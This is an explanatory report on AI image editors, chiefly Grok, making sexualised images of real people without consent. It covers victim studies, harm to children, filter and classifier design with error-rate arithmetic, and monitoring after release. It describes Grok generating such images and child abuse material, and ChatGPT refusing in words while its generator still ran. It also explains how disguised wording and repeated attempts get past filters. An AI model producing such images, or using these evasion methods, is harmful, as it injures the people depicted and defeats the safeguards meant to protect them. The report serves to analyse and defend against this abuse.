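The number of users also matters, because a low failure rate in a test can still mean a great many victims when an editor is widely used. Notebookcheck cites a survey in which ChatGPT reached 71 per cent of AI users in Germany, and Google's editor had produced over 5 billion images by October 2025. If one in a thousand of those images had been a sexualised picture of a real person, there would have been over 5 million of them, more than the most-quoted estimate of sexualised images for Grok's eleven days. Nobody outside Google knows whether the true rate was anywhere near that,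 because only the companies have the records needed to work it out.

@Grok published its edits by default, and none of the other products in these tests did. When someone alters a woman's picture in ChatGPT, the result isn't automatically shown to an audience, but she may never find out about it and so can't complain.

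## What harm do these images do?

If a man sexualises a photograph of a colleague and she never learns of it, she feels no distress, but he has still wronged her. *'It's Torture for the Soul'* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) separates the wrong, which is making or sharing a sexual image of someone without consent, from the harm, which is what follows in that person's life. People react differently to the same abuse, so victims shouldn't have to suffer in a particular way before others accept that they were wronged.

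### What victims describe

Between November 2017 and July 2018, McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse, 25 each in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. The term covers making or sharing nude or sexual images of someone without consent, and threatening to share them. Sixty-seven of the participants were women, and 51 of the participants were under 30. The researchers recruited most participants through social media and only a few through support organisations.

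Many participants, though not all, felt that the abuse had divided their lives into before and after. Most described it as constant, because a picture online can resurface at any time. Some dreaded this whenever an email arrived. Many cut themselves off from friends, family and the internet, and felt less safe and less free than before. The researchers call these experiences social rupture, constancy, existential threat, isolation and constrained liberty. People abused by strangers described much the same harm as those abused by partners. This matters for X, where users have often never met the people they target.

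Only "a very small number" of the 75 had been victims of digitally altered images, so the study can't show whether a fake hurts as much as a real photograph. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues took up that question in *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026). In June 2024 they interviewed 15 Australian adults who had been victims of sexualised deepfakes and ten who had made or shared such images, or threatened to. The victims reported anxiety, depression, shame and strained family relationships, much as victims of real images do.

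They also described having to prove that the pictures were fake, a burden that victims of real images don't have. One woman's abuser sent her fabricated pictures, insisted they were of her and told her nobody else would know whether they were. Another woman found that someone had used fakes of her to open an account on a subscription site. One of her managers followed the account and thought it was her side business until she told him it wasn't.

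Showing that an image is fake may not undo the damage. Flynn and colleagues cite experiments in which some people went on relying on a deepfake after learning that it was fabricated. The police may also take a fake less seriously. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*, an investigation that draws on 25 victims' accounts, describes a journalist in Rio de Janeiro whom the police treated as overreacting because the pictures were not real. Police in the UK told a sex worker that they could do little about an AI-generated photograph.

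The Australian study is small and its participants volunteered, so it can't establish how common these harms are. It also had no comparison group of people whose real images had been shared, and relied on earlier research to compare their experiences. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* reports 25 interviews from the same month, with the same split between victims and perpetrators. These are presumably the same interviews, so the two papers don't corroborate each other. The burden of proving that an image is fake is still a convincing example of a distinct harm, since people whose real photographs have leaked don't face it.

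In surveys cited by Flynn and colleagues, the share of adults who said they had been victims of sexualised deepfakes ranged from 1.8 to 14.1 per cent. Such surveys miss victims who never discovered the images.

### Making, threatening and publishing

Some harm begins as soon as the victim learns that the image exists, even if nobody else has seen it. One woman in the Australian study felt violated, exposed and betrayed. Victims also can't know whether the maker has shown the picture to anyone, which adds to the harm. A man who had taken part in such abuse said his group hadn't cared about the woman's side because they assumed the picture would never get back to her. But once the maker has shared a picture, he has little control over whether it reaches her.

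A threat to publish intimate pictures can do serious damage even if nothing is published. One woman interviewed by McGlynn and colleagues took an overdose while waiting to find out whether someone would send out her pictures. Blackmailers once needed a real intimate photograph, but with an AI editor they can make a fake from an ordinary portrait. AlgorithmWatch describes a refugee in Turkey who had done sex work and kept identifying details out of the advertisements. After an argument about politics, a colleague sent the refugee fabricated nude pictures and threatened to go to the authorities.

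Once an image is published, other people's reactions can also harm the victim. Victims in the Australian study worried about background checks, gossip in small towns and what their parents would see. Some feared that men who had seen the pictures would assume they were sexually available and approach them. These fears did not always come true, but the study recorded actual consequences, including threats of violence against one woman and her mother.

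Image editors are built to preserve the background of a picture, which can also do harm by revealing where the victim lives. In a Polish case that AlgorithmWatch describes, someone sent fabricated nudes of a former partner to the partner's family, and the images then spread online. The original photographs showed parts of the victim's home and neighbourhood, and people were eventually able to work out the address from them. The victim had to move and spent months in unstable housing.

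Financial harm is less well documented than distress. All the sex workers AlgorithmWatch interviewed reported losing income because they had become afraid to advertise, but AlgorithmWatch gives no amounts. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that sexualised deepfakes create a real risk of significant reputational, psychological and financial harm, and gave lost job opportunities and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) as examples of financial harm. This is a legal finding about risk and does not measure what happened to people depicted by Grok.

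Fontana and colleagues point out that making and publishing an image on X were a single act, so the target had no time to persuade the maker not to share it. Users had Grok sexualise the musician Julie Yukari's New Year's Eve photograph. She told Reuters that she wanted to hide from everyone's eyes and felt shame for a body that was "not even mine".

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images of her. According to the Associated Press, she said that X first told her the images did not violate its policies, and that she lives in fear of the people who view them. No court had tested her statement, which is part of a claim for damages, but it closely resembles what the interviewees in both studies described, and they had no lawsuit at stake.

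St. Clair also said she felt the nightmare would never stop while Grok continued to generate the images. Her fear is reasonable, because someone with access to a permissive editor can replace a deleted fake within seconds, whereas taking down a leaked photograph can at least reduce the number of copies in circulation.

### Harm to children

Survey results vary even more for young people than for adults. Flynn and colleagues cite a survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn, in which 6 per cent of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 said they had been victims of sexualised deepfakes. In another survey, 36.3 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 said that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without consent. The surveys differ in method and age range, so the gap doesn't show a rise over time.

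RTÉ's *Number of garda investigations into Grok AI rises to 244* reports that the number of Irish police investigations into Grok had grown from 200 to 244, and that around half related to child sexual abuse material. Assistant Commissioner Angela Willis gave these figures to a parliamentary committee in March 2026.

The 244 Garda investigations can't be read as a count of child victims. In January the police had described all 200 investigations at that point as concerning child abuse images, according to The Irish Times' *Number of Garda investigations into Grok AI images rises to 244* (2026), so either the mix of cases had changed or the earlier description was too broad. Holmes, in *Grok management prosecutions for AI child abuse images not ruled out*, calls the 244 "referrals", which suggests that the police had yet to confirm some of them.

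Willis also said that the police had received fewer than ten reports about AI-made intimate images of adults. Adult women were the main targets of Grok's users, so the number is probably low because adults rarely go to the police. The experience of the women in Rio and the UK may partly explain why.

The most detailed allegations come from a class action that three Tennessee teenagers filed against xAI in March 2026. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that abusers had turned ordinary photographs, including one plaintiff's school yearbook and homecoming pictures, into CSAM. Two more plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, joined in July, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The alleged perpetrators include one plaintiff's friend and another's stepfather,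 and the complaint accuses them of trading the material with others online.

The complaint alleges that the plaintiff's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 illegal images and videos from a single photograph of her as a child. She was in her twenties when the suit was amended. If the allegation is true, she was harmed as an adult through a photograph taken about a decade or more earlier. The complaint describes an extreme personal crisis as she coped with what he had done while helping her mother after his death.

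It is less clear which company's model made the images of the three teenagers. *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reported that the original suit alleged xAI's model powered the app involved. The amended suit also alleges that the app relied on image tools from Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, and adds that company as a defendant. The harm to the teenagers is the same either way, but until the model is identified, their case is weaker evidence about Grok than the stepfather's case.

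### Injury and humiliation without nudity

During the January surge, some users had Grok add blood and bruises to photographs of women. Harrison Dupré notes that some of the sexualised images also placed women in violent and humiliating scenes. The edits that removed women's hijabs or ridiculed men did similar harm.

A definition based on nudity misses such pictures because it measures how much of the body is visible. A picture of a fully clothed woman with a bruised face would pass. The definition also leaves out part of the injury in pictures it does cover. St. Clair, who is Jewish, alleges that one image showed her in a bikini covered in swastikas. A nudity filter might flag the bikini, but the swastikas would not affect the result.

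Nudity is a popular test because people can judge it fairly consistently and software can detect it. Whether a picture is degrading often depends on facts that the picture doesn't show. A swastika may be part of an actor's costume in a war film, and a bare head means something different for a woman who always wears a hijab in public. A classifier given only the finished picture lacks this information, but one that is also given the original photograph could at least detect that somebody had removed a headscarf or added a wound.

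Lawmakers face the same choice. In April 2026, Canadian legislators amended a criminal-law bill to cover AI-made images and "nearly nude" ones. They voted down a proposal to also cover images that show a person in a humiliating context, such as covered in blood or bruises. A ban on humiliating pictures could reach satire and political cartoons, which are often meant to humiliate. But a narrower rule could distinguish a realistic picture of an injured private person from a cartoon of a minister by taking account of realism and of who is depicted.

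Research on victims has a similar gap. McGlynn and colleagues recruited people whose abuse involved nude or sexual images, and Flynn and colleagues required a nude, sexually explicit or otherwise intimate context. Neither study was designed to find out how a picture showing a woman beaten or without her hijab affects her. Users have made such pictures. Testimony such as St. Clair's makes it reasonable to infer, though it does not prove, that they cause comparable distress.

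### When people believe the picture

Sexual fakes can also deceive the public. AlgorithmWatch mentions a fabricated photograph of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, on a bed in a chemise. It caused an uproar, and she debunked it herself. A prime minister can reach the whole country with a denial, but the Australian woman with the fake subscription account had to correct people one at a time.

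Other deceptive edits harm people who aren't in the picture. A customer could add a crack to a photograph of an undamaged delivery to get a refund, or a dent to a photograph of a car to support an insurance claim. An AI editor suits this kind of fraud because the rest of the photograph is genuine and shows the claimant's own property. The request also looks ordinary, since an illustrator might ask for a dented car. The seller or insurer loses money, and honest customers may face higher prices or slower claims.

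The chatbot tests by Dismislab, NewsGuard and CORRECTIV showed that forged identity cards and false news pictures are easy to make. They did not show whether anyone would believe these images or lose money because of them, so the harm is feared but not documented, at least on this evidence.

Insurers and retailers can count only the frauds they detect, so a rise in their loss figures might reflect more fraud or better detection. To measure losses from AI editing, they would also need to separate pictures altered with AI from those altered with ordinary software, and from genuine photographs of damage that the claimant caused on purpose.

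A false "unmasking" can harm a stranger even when the user means well. A user might ask an AI editor to remove the mask from a person in a news photograph, or to sharpen a blurred face, and treat the result as an identification. But the editor generates whatever the camera didn't record, so the face is only a plausible guess. If it resembles a real person, others may accuse him of something he had nothing to do with.

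Consent rules wouldn't protect a man wrongly accused because of one of these images, since nobody uploaded a photograph of him. Victims of sexual fakes can sometimes show that the picture is a distorted version of their own, but he has no original to point to and may have to prove that he was somewhere else. Because of how these models work, such mistakes are very likely wherever people treat the output as evidence, though this doesn't establish how many people have been wrongly accused.

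### Withdrawal from public life

Victims in both interview studies became less active online. Some of McGlynn and colleagues' participants closed their online profiles, and many others restricted what they shared. Those who returned to social media used it less. One woman in the Australian study had given up social media, and another now sent photographs only to close friends and family. It is well established that some victims withdraw in these ways, but the interviews can't show what proportion do.

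Several women became targets after speaking out or, like Yukari, received more abuse when they protested. In the Associated Press's *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), British MP Jess Asato says someone used Grok to make fake bikini images of her after she criticised deepfake pornography. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation that found sexual fakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. These cases suggest that some users make sexual images to punish women for taking part in public life, but there are too few cases to show how often this happens.

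A broader claim is that women who have never been targeted also post less because they fear they will be. This is plausible, since nobody could opt out of X's edit button. To test it, researchers would have to compare what women and men posted before and after the button appeared, and separate its effect from other reasons for posting less or leaving X. The record engagement that X announced in January doesn't count against the claim, because total activity can rise while some women post less or leave.

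Public testimony may understate how much victims withdraw. Asato went to court, Yukari spoke to reporters, and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, responded publicly when users had Grok sexualise her photographs. A woman who has deleted her accounts and wants nobody to look for the pictures is much less likely to appear in a news report. Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have missed the people who suffered most.

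Easy tools may also make this abuse seem normal. Perpetrators in the Australian study called it fun, banter or mucking about, and one was surprised at how simple it was. Some said they considered the consequences only afterwards. If they are typical, a mass-market editor could draw in people who would never have looked for a nudify app. The accounts of these perpetrators can't establish that, because they were only ten volunteers and spoke more than a year before the surge on X.

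Posting fewer photographs gives women only limited protection, because an editor needs just one. Friends, employers and schools also post pictures of them, and the Tennessee case began with school photographs.

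## What can stop an unwanted edit before the user sees it?

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks, in innocuous words, for an edit that would leave her in her underwear. The developer can screen his instruction and the photograph, train the image model to avoid such pictures, and inspect the finished picture before he sees it. These measures use different information, so one may catch what another misses. None of them helps unless the developer has decided to forbid such pictures.

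### A rule the product can enforce

If the policy bans nudity but not underwear, a user can edit a photo to show someone in underwear even when every filter works as designed. This may have happened with @Grok in May 2025.

A rule also has to depend on something the product can check. A ban on sexualised pictures made without consent prohibits the right images, but the product can't tell from the photograph or the instruction whether the person pictured agreed. A ban on sexualised edits of any real person is cruder but much easier to enforce, because software can usually detect that an upload shows a realistic human being. However, it also stops adults from having such pictures made of themselves.

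The Privacy Commissioner of Canada came close to recommending the cruder rule. xAI and X had no way to verify consent, so the commissioner thought they should have had safeguards that effectively prevented Grok from making sexualised deepfakes.

### Checking the instruction

A word filter compares the instruction with a list of forbidden terms. It is fast and takes little compute, but it has no access to the photograph and can't estimate what the edit would look like. The man's request contains none of the listed words, so it passes. The filter may refuse a shop's request for a new background behind a swimsuit because the request names the product.

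A language model can assess what the user's instruction means. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI runs such a check on each request before the image model receives it. The check can also consider earlier messages, such as one in which the user asked for the same thing more bluntly. But the text alone may not show whether the picture is of a mannequin or a colleague.

### Checking the photograph

Hash lists are the most reliable check on an upload, but they only catch known images. OpenAI matches uploads against known CSAM that its child-safety team has flagged or that comes from a library vetted by Thorn. A match is strong evidence because somebody has already confirmed what the original shows. Hash matching can't stop a user from uploading an ordinary party photograph to make an unwanted image, because the photograph is harmless and on no list, and the edited image doesn't exist yet.

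Developers use classifiers to find abusive images that nobody has catalogued. Until recently, outsiders had almost no evidence of how well these worked. In November 2026 OpenAI released one free to vetted organisations, a measure it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That would make each flag about twice as likely to be right. At fal, a company that tested the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

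OpenAI also published results by race, which show a gap that a single average catch rate would have hidden. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other groups. It therefore missed images tagged Black two and a half to four times as often. The gap in real use depends on how closely the test images resemble real cases. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for disclosing the gap, since other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures and theirs could be better or worse.

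The new classifier also estimates whether an abusive image is AI-made. Brooks (2026), who heads Google's work on children and families, describes a Google system that tags such material. Knowing this presumably helps investigators decide where a child may need rescuing, but it doesn't affect whether an image editor should block the image.

None of these tools would flag the party photograph. It shows a realistic person who looks adult. Those facts become useful when the product combines them with the instruction, because a request about clothing is more suspicious when the upload is a snapshot of a real woman. The joint check on picture and prompt in Images 2.5 is meant to detect malicious edits of this kind. OpenAI's summary for the earlier Images 2.0 listed text classifiers, image classifiers and a final check on the result, but didn't mention a combined check. Yang and colleagues also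 recommend judging the picture and prompt together.

### The model's own refusal

A chatbot can decline in words, or the image model can fail to draw what the man asked for. Training can make a model less likely to produce NSII, so that it returns the colleague fully dressed even if the instruction implied otherwise. This protection applies wherever the model is used, and it doesn't depend on a filter recognising the request.

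It is also hard to specify, because training changes how likely a model is to produce something and leaves no rule that developers can read. They have to test which requests still work. A written refusal doesn't prevent the image unless the product also stops the image generator. In one of CORRECTIV's tests, ChatGPT refused in words but didn't stop the generator.

### Comparing the picture before and after

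Checking the finished picture avoids the problem of wording, since a picture of the colleague in her underwear looks the same however the man phrased his request. But a classifier that receives only the finished picture may be unable to distinguish the colleague from a model in an underwear advertisement, and it may block a family's beach photograph in which the user changed only the sky.

Software that has both the original and the edited picture can check what changed. In the colleague's picture, the face is the same but most of the clothing is gone, while in the beach picture the clothing is the same and the sky is different. Comparing the pictures can therefore reduce both missed violations and refusals of harmless edits. It can also detect nudity that the user never requested, which a filter that checks the words of the instruction would miss.

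The study of Grok's public conversations in February and March 2026 gives a rough idea of how well this might work, although it was designed to count NSII. The researchers' model compared the pictures before and after editing, and a human reviewer then rejected 1,117 of the conversations it had flagged. Used as a filter, the model would have wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of the conversations without confirmed NSII. In a smaller test, it flagged more than 98 per cent of the conversations that most annotators considered NSII.

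That is a good result for a model nobody had trained for the task, but the 98 per cent figure comes from few cases. The researchers also told the model to look for explicit requests, so the test gives little evidence of how well it catches disguised ones. To catch those, a developer would have to instruct the model to judge the change in the picture, whatever the user had typed.

Comparing the edited picture with the original photograph can't establish consent. If the user has already altered the photograph with another tool, the product will treat the altered version as the original. The product also has to generate the picture before it can check it, which uses computing time even when the picture is blocked. OpenAI does not mention such a comparison in its card for Images 2.5.

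### What xAI had before December 2025

Grok nominally had checks at most of these points before the surge. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it filtered both inputs and outputs, partly with classifiers triggered by particular words. It also moderated content and used hash lists, including one from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that receives reports of CSAM.

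In its privacy assessment, xAI also relied on a limit on how many requests people could make without logging in. It reasoned that anyone who wanted to misuse Grok would then probably need an account, which xAI could ban.

Most of these measures could do little about the pictures people were making. Hash lists were no use against a surge of new pictures, mostly of adults. The limit on people without accounts didn't affect @Grok, because only people with X accounts can tag it. Banning users afterwards works better against a few persistent offenders than against a large number of users.

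That left the filters, which let through even plain requests. xAI's safeguards have similar names to those on OpenAI's list. This is a good reason to give such lists little weight unless the developer also publishes what its filters are set to block and how often they fail.

### OpenAI's published figures

To test Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and recorded each outcome. The table gives results for Sunburst, one of the product's two image models. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, which has its own system card.

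| Subject of the prompts | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other, including compromising pictures of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

Most of the prompts produced a harmless picture without being blocked, but the filters blocked nearly nine in ten of the sexual prompts. Of the prompts that did not produce a harmless picture, the filters stopped about 95 per cent overall, 99 per cent of the sexual ones and 78 per cent of those about wrongdoing. These rates somewhat overstate how well the filters work, because some of the blocked prompts might have produced a harmless picture anyway.

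The low figure of 0.52 per cent for sexual content rests on few failures. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts in which one forbidden picture got through, compared with four for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant change between the versions in how often users would see a forbidden picture.

The 0.52 per cent failure rate doesn't measure the man's chance of success, because OpenAI gives no separate result for sexualised edits of uploaded photographs of real people. Such requests could count as sexual content or as "other", where the failure rate was three times as high. The prompts were also deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often ordinary users receive forbidden pictures.

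The test can't measure how often models refuse harmless requests, because every prompt in it was meant to produce something forbidden. Yang and colleagues did test harmless requests, and older models from OpenAI and Google blocked more than a tenth of them.

In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the API repeatedly blocks pictures that ChatGPT will make. This is one person's account. According to the error message quoted in the post, the check on the output blocked the image for sexual content. Such detail helps an honest developer work out what went wrong, but it would equally help someone probing the filters to learn which one had stopped a request.

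### What a filter does to a million edits

Suppose users request 1,000,000 edits and 3 per cent of them violate the policy. A filter catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the harmless edits. It stops 28,500 of the 30,000 violations and misses 1,500. It also blocks 19,400 of the 970,000 harmless edits.

The rates are illustrative, but the 3 per cent is close to the share of NSII among the pictures @Grok made in public in early 2026, and the two error rates are similar to those of the filters described above.

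Now change only the share of violations, from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent:

| | 3% violate the policy | 0.3% violate the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Violations stopped | 28,500 | 2,850 |
| Violations missed | 1,500 | 150 |
| Harmless edits blocked | 19,400 | 19,940 |
| Share of all blocks that are wrong | 40.5% | 87.5% |

The filter is as accurate as before, but seven out of eight blocked requests now come from users who did nothing wrong. A developer whose users mostly behave well will therefore get complaints that its filter is much too strict, and will be tempted to loosen it. When misuse surges, the same filter looks much more reasonable because a larger share of its blocks are correct.

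Whether blocking harmless edits is justified depends on what the filter prevents. In the first case, it blocks roughly two harmless edits for every three violations it stops. This is clearly justified if the violations are sexualised pictures of real women, since most people whose edits are wrongly blocked lose only a minute and are slightly annoyed, but it probably isn't if the violations are mildly rude cartoons. A developer should therefore set a different threshold for each kind of harm.

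If a second filter had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, only 75 violations would get past both, but the number of harmless edits blocked would almost double, to 38,412. In practice, their errors overlap. Two filters that check only the text will tend to miss the same disguised request, so the second should check something else, such as the finished image.

The arithmetic is also per request, but a blocked user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 times would be more likely than not to succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, and a persistent user may learn from each failure. A filter that stops 95 per cent of requests may therefore stop a much smaller share of determined users, unless the product also limits repeated attempts.

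Even low error rates produce many errors in the biggest products. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At the rates in the first example, a filter would miss 6 million violations and wrongly block nearly 78 million requests every week. There is no evidence that 3 per cent of requests to OpenAI's tools violate its policy, and the true share may be far lower. But if it were 3 per cent, even a filter that missed only one violation in a thousand would let through 120,000 a week.

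### Repairing a picture instead of refusing

A developer can reduce over-refusal by correcting a picture instead of blocking it. *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to do this. The model receives a prompt and the picture generated from it, writes an assessment, and, if it finds something unsafe, redraws the picture with as few changes as it can. It repeats this with each new version until it accepts the result.

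The researchers built the training data from 27,253 prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated a picture for each, and OpenAI's GPT-4o classified it as safe or unsafe. If it was unsafe, GPT-4o listed what to change and rewrote the prompt, and Stable Diffusion generated the next version. This went on for up to four rounds.

On two collections of harmful prompts, SafeEditor's repairs raised the share of safe pictures from 85.26 to 94.35 per cent, which removed a little over three-fifths of the unsafe ones. PromptGuard, which modifies the prompt beforehand, reached 96.92 per cent, but its pictures matched the users' requests much less well. On a standard measure of this match, the score fell from 33.57 to 25.06 with PromptGuard and to 32.55 with SafeEditor.

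Zhang and colleagues also compared SafeEditor with four filters on a collection consisting mostly of harmless prompts that look harmful. The filters wrongly rejected between 0.83 and 31.42 per cent of the safe pictures, and SafeEditor rejected 0.13 per cent. This comparison favours SafeEditor, because its result counts as an error only if the model still rejects the picture after three rounds of editing. If it unnecessarily altered a harmless picture, the user would not get what they asked for, but the figure would not include that error.

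The experiments used pictures generated from text, so they don't show how well the method would work on a user's own photographs. The method seems best suited to removing unwanted content that appears by accident. For example, if a children's app draws a teddy bear pirate with a cutlass, the method can remove the cutlass and leave the costume, so the child gets a picture instead of a refusal.

Repair is a poor answer to an abusive request like the one from the man with the party photograph, and the product should return nothing instead. A repair that replaced nudity with underwear would still give him NSII, much like the "less explicit" version that Grok offered in the Guardian's test. Even if the repair restored all her clothes, he could take the result to another editor.

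### Restricting whose photographs users can edit

All these checks try to sort good edits from bad ones. A developer can make the task easier by offering less.

The broadest restriction is to refuse photographs of people. OpenAI restricted uploads showing photorealistic people when it launched its video generator Sora 2, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. The product then only has to detect a person, which is far easier than judging what an edit would do to them. But users can no longer brighten a family portrait or try out a haircut, and such edits are a large part of a general-purpose photo editor's appeal.

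A social network has a narrower option because it records who posted each picture. X could let @Grok edit only photographs that the requester had posted. This would have blocked the typical request of the December surge, a reply under somebody else's photo, however the user phrased it. It wouldn't protect a woman whose former partner posts the photograph himself. A stranger could also still save another woman's picture and upload it as his own, but this would take an extra step, and the edit would no longer appear automatically beneath her post.

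An opt-out, such as the one US attorneys general demanded for X, lets the person who posted a photograph decide whether it can be edited. The setting protects everyone from the first day if editing is off by default, but only people who have heard of the setting if editing is on. Meta left editing on by default in its short-lived Instagram feature.

xAI could make such a setting harder to evade by fingerprinting protected photographs and refusing copies on every surface, much as developers already do with known CSAM. Fingerprints would identify copies of a particular photograph. They would not recognise a different picture of the same woman, and they would do nothing for people who appear in other users' posts or have no account on X.

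A product could check directly whether the person in the photograph consents to the edit. It could ask the user to prove with a live selfie that the photograph shows them, or, if it shows someone else, send that person a request and wait for approval. But the selfie requires people to hand over biometric data, and an approval request might itself become a way to harass someone.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that verifying consent might be impractical on a general-purpose social network or a freely available chatbot, but did not excuse the companies, because their own design choices had created the difficulty. A sensible compromise would be to require verified consent only for sexualised edits, and to refuse those edits by default. A developer that finds verification too expensive can then choose not to offer sexualised edits of real people.

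Requiring payment reduces the number of people who can use an editor and links each user to a payment. After restricting @Grok to subscribers, xAI stopped non-paying users from making pictures and videos in the Imagine tab of its separate app and website, and limited how much they could make in the chat tab. Charging for access may deter casual misuse, and it makes a ban a greater loss to the user. But a subscriber's picture does the same harm as anyone else's, and the developer earns money from the person making it. NSII continued among paying users of @Grok in February and March.

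Regional blocks can fit each country's law, but they protect people poorly. Developers usually apply them based on where the user appears to be, which the user can disguise. More importantly, the woman in the photograph may live in a country that bans such pictures while the user lives in one that doesn't, and a block based on his location won't protect her. The developer also has to maintain separate rules for each place and make sure none of them fails.

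Protective noise is the only measure here that doesn't depend on the developer. Before posting a photograph, a person runs it through software that alters the pixels in a way people barely notice but that disrupts how an image model encodes the picture. If the noise works, an edit of the photograph comes out distorted or looks little like the original.

Compressing or resizing the photograph can weaken the protective pattern, and social networks routinely do both. A pattern designed against one model may also fail against another. Someone who wants to misuse the picture can save a copy and wait for a new model, and the person who posted it can't update that copy. People at risk would also have to add a pattern to every picture before posting it and persuade anyone else who posts pictures of them to do the same.

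## How can a company detect misuse after release?

A filter's log shows which requests it blocked, but doesn't distinguish the unwanted pictures it missed from acceptable ones. A developer that only counts blocks therefore can't tell how many unwanted pictures get through. To find out, it has to examine pictures that passed every check.

### Sampling, correcting and searching again

The simplest method is for staff to review a random sample of finished pictures every day. Suppose again that 3 per cent violate the policy. In a sample of 1,000, reviewers would expect to find about 30 violations, and would rarely find more than 45 by chance. If misuse doubled overnight, they would find about 60 and notice the increase the same day.

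Random sampling works badly for rare violations. If the share were 0.15 per cent, the same sample would contain only one or two, too few to distinguish a real doubling of the rate from chance. The rarest violations may also be the most serious, as with CSAM. For these, the developer needs classifiers that scan every picture and pass the suspicious ones to reviewers.

A change in requests can be easier to spot than a change in pictures. @Grok's daily output rose about fourteenfold at New Year, which a count of images per hour would have shown. Other warning signs are a jump in edits to photographs that other people posted, many users suddenly typing the same unusual phrase, and accounts that keep trying after a refusal.

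Once reviewers confirm a new kind of misuse, the developer should first restrict the feature while engineers work out why the filters failed. After fixing the filters, it should add the confirmed cases to a permanent test set and rerun the tests whenever it changes a filter or a model. Otherwise an old gap can reopen unnoticed, as may have happened with the block that xAI introduced in May 2025.

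A corrected filter blocks only new unwanted images, so the company also has to run it on everything users made earlier to find the ones still online. Before deleting anything illegal, the company should preserve the evidence the police will need.

Companies usually count offences by account. If ten users each sexualise the same woman once, the company records ten first offences. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend mechanisms that detect when the same person is targeted repeatedly. An image fingerprint can link edits of the same photograph, but linking different photographs of the same person would require face recognition, which raises privacy problems of its own.

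Banning accounts also moves some users elsewhere. Ding and colleagues recount that when Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many members moved to Mr. Deepfakes. A ban still protects people on the service that imposes it, but a drop in the misuse a company detects on its own service doesn't prove that the abuse has stopped.

### Public and private signals

How much a company can learn, and who can check its work, depends on the surface.

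| Signal | Public thread on X | Private app or website |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the finished picture | Anyone can read the thread | Only the company has them, unless the user shares a link |
| Refused and repeated attempts | Readers see some of them | Only the company has them |
| Complaints from the person pictured | Likely, because she may see the reply | Unlikely, unless the picture reaches her |
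| Spread of the picture | X can count views and reposts | The company loses track once the user saves it |

When people misuse a private app, outsiders don't give the company an early warning, so its own monitoring has to be better there than on a public feed.

This monitoring intrudes on innocent users, who upload pictures of their families and their medical conditions. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked xAI and X to monitor regularly for sexualised deepfakes, but "in a privacy protective manner". A company could do this by having software scan everything and showing staff only the flagged pictures and a small random sample, with the account details removed.

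xAI said that it could not reliably count harmful pictures in its separate app and website, yet its privacy policy allows it to collect both users' prompts and Grok's outputs. If it keeps them even briefly, it could estimate the number from a random sample without having to find every case. The likelier explanation is that xAI had not set up such a measurement before the commissioner asked for one.

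### How X and xAI responded in December 2025

The "low" risk rating in xAI's privacy assessment was a prediction, and xAI could have checked it after release by measuring how often sexualised deepfakes got through. Press reports in May 2025 were already evidence against that rating.

X's privacy assessment covered the Aurora model, and X did not extend it to Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after Grok Imagine had replaced Aurora.

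According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, X and xAI began searches they called "sweeps" on 28 December, after people had raised concerns publicly. The sweeps led the companies to review further categories of pictures and prompts, and the companies ran more sweeps in early January.

The company should have found the problem through its own monitoring. It still knew about the problem by 28 December, three days before the surge of images began on New Year's Eve, but it did not restrict the tool until 8 January. During the surge, its slow response was therefore a worse failure than its monitoring. A temporary shutdown on 28 December would have prevented most of the public images that outsiders later counted.

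X claims in its updated privacy assessment that the episode "evidences the effectiveness of this incident response protocol", but doesn't explain what the protocol involves. The commissioner, who had found the response too slow, disagreed.

To avoid such delays, a company could decide before launch what would trigger a pause, such as a certain number of confirmed NSII cases in the daily sample. Managers would then not have to weigh a shutdown against record engagement during a crisis.

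A company learns little about misuse from complaints alone. X, which had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada, removed 126 posts after reports from there. That figure includes only posts that somebody found and reported, and that X agreed broke the rules. X did not say how many reports it rejected, so the figure also doesn't show how well the complaints system worked.

### What happens when someone complains

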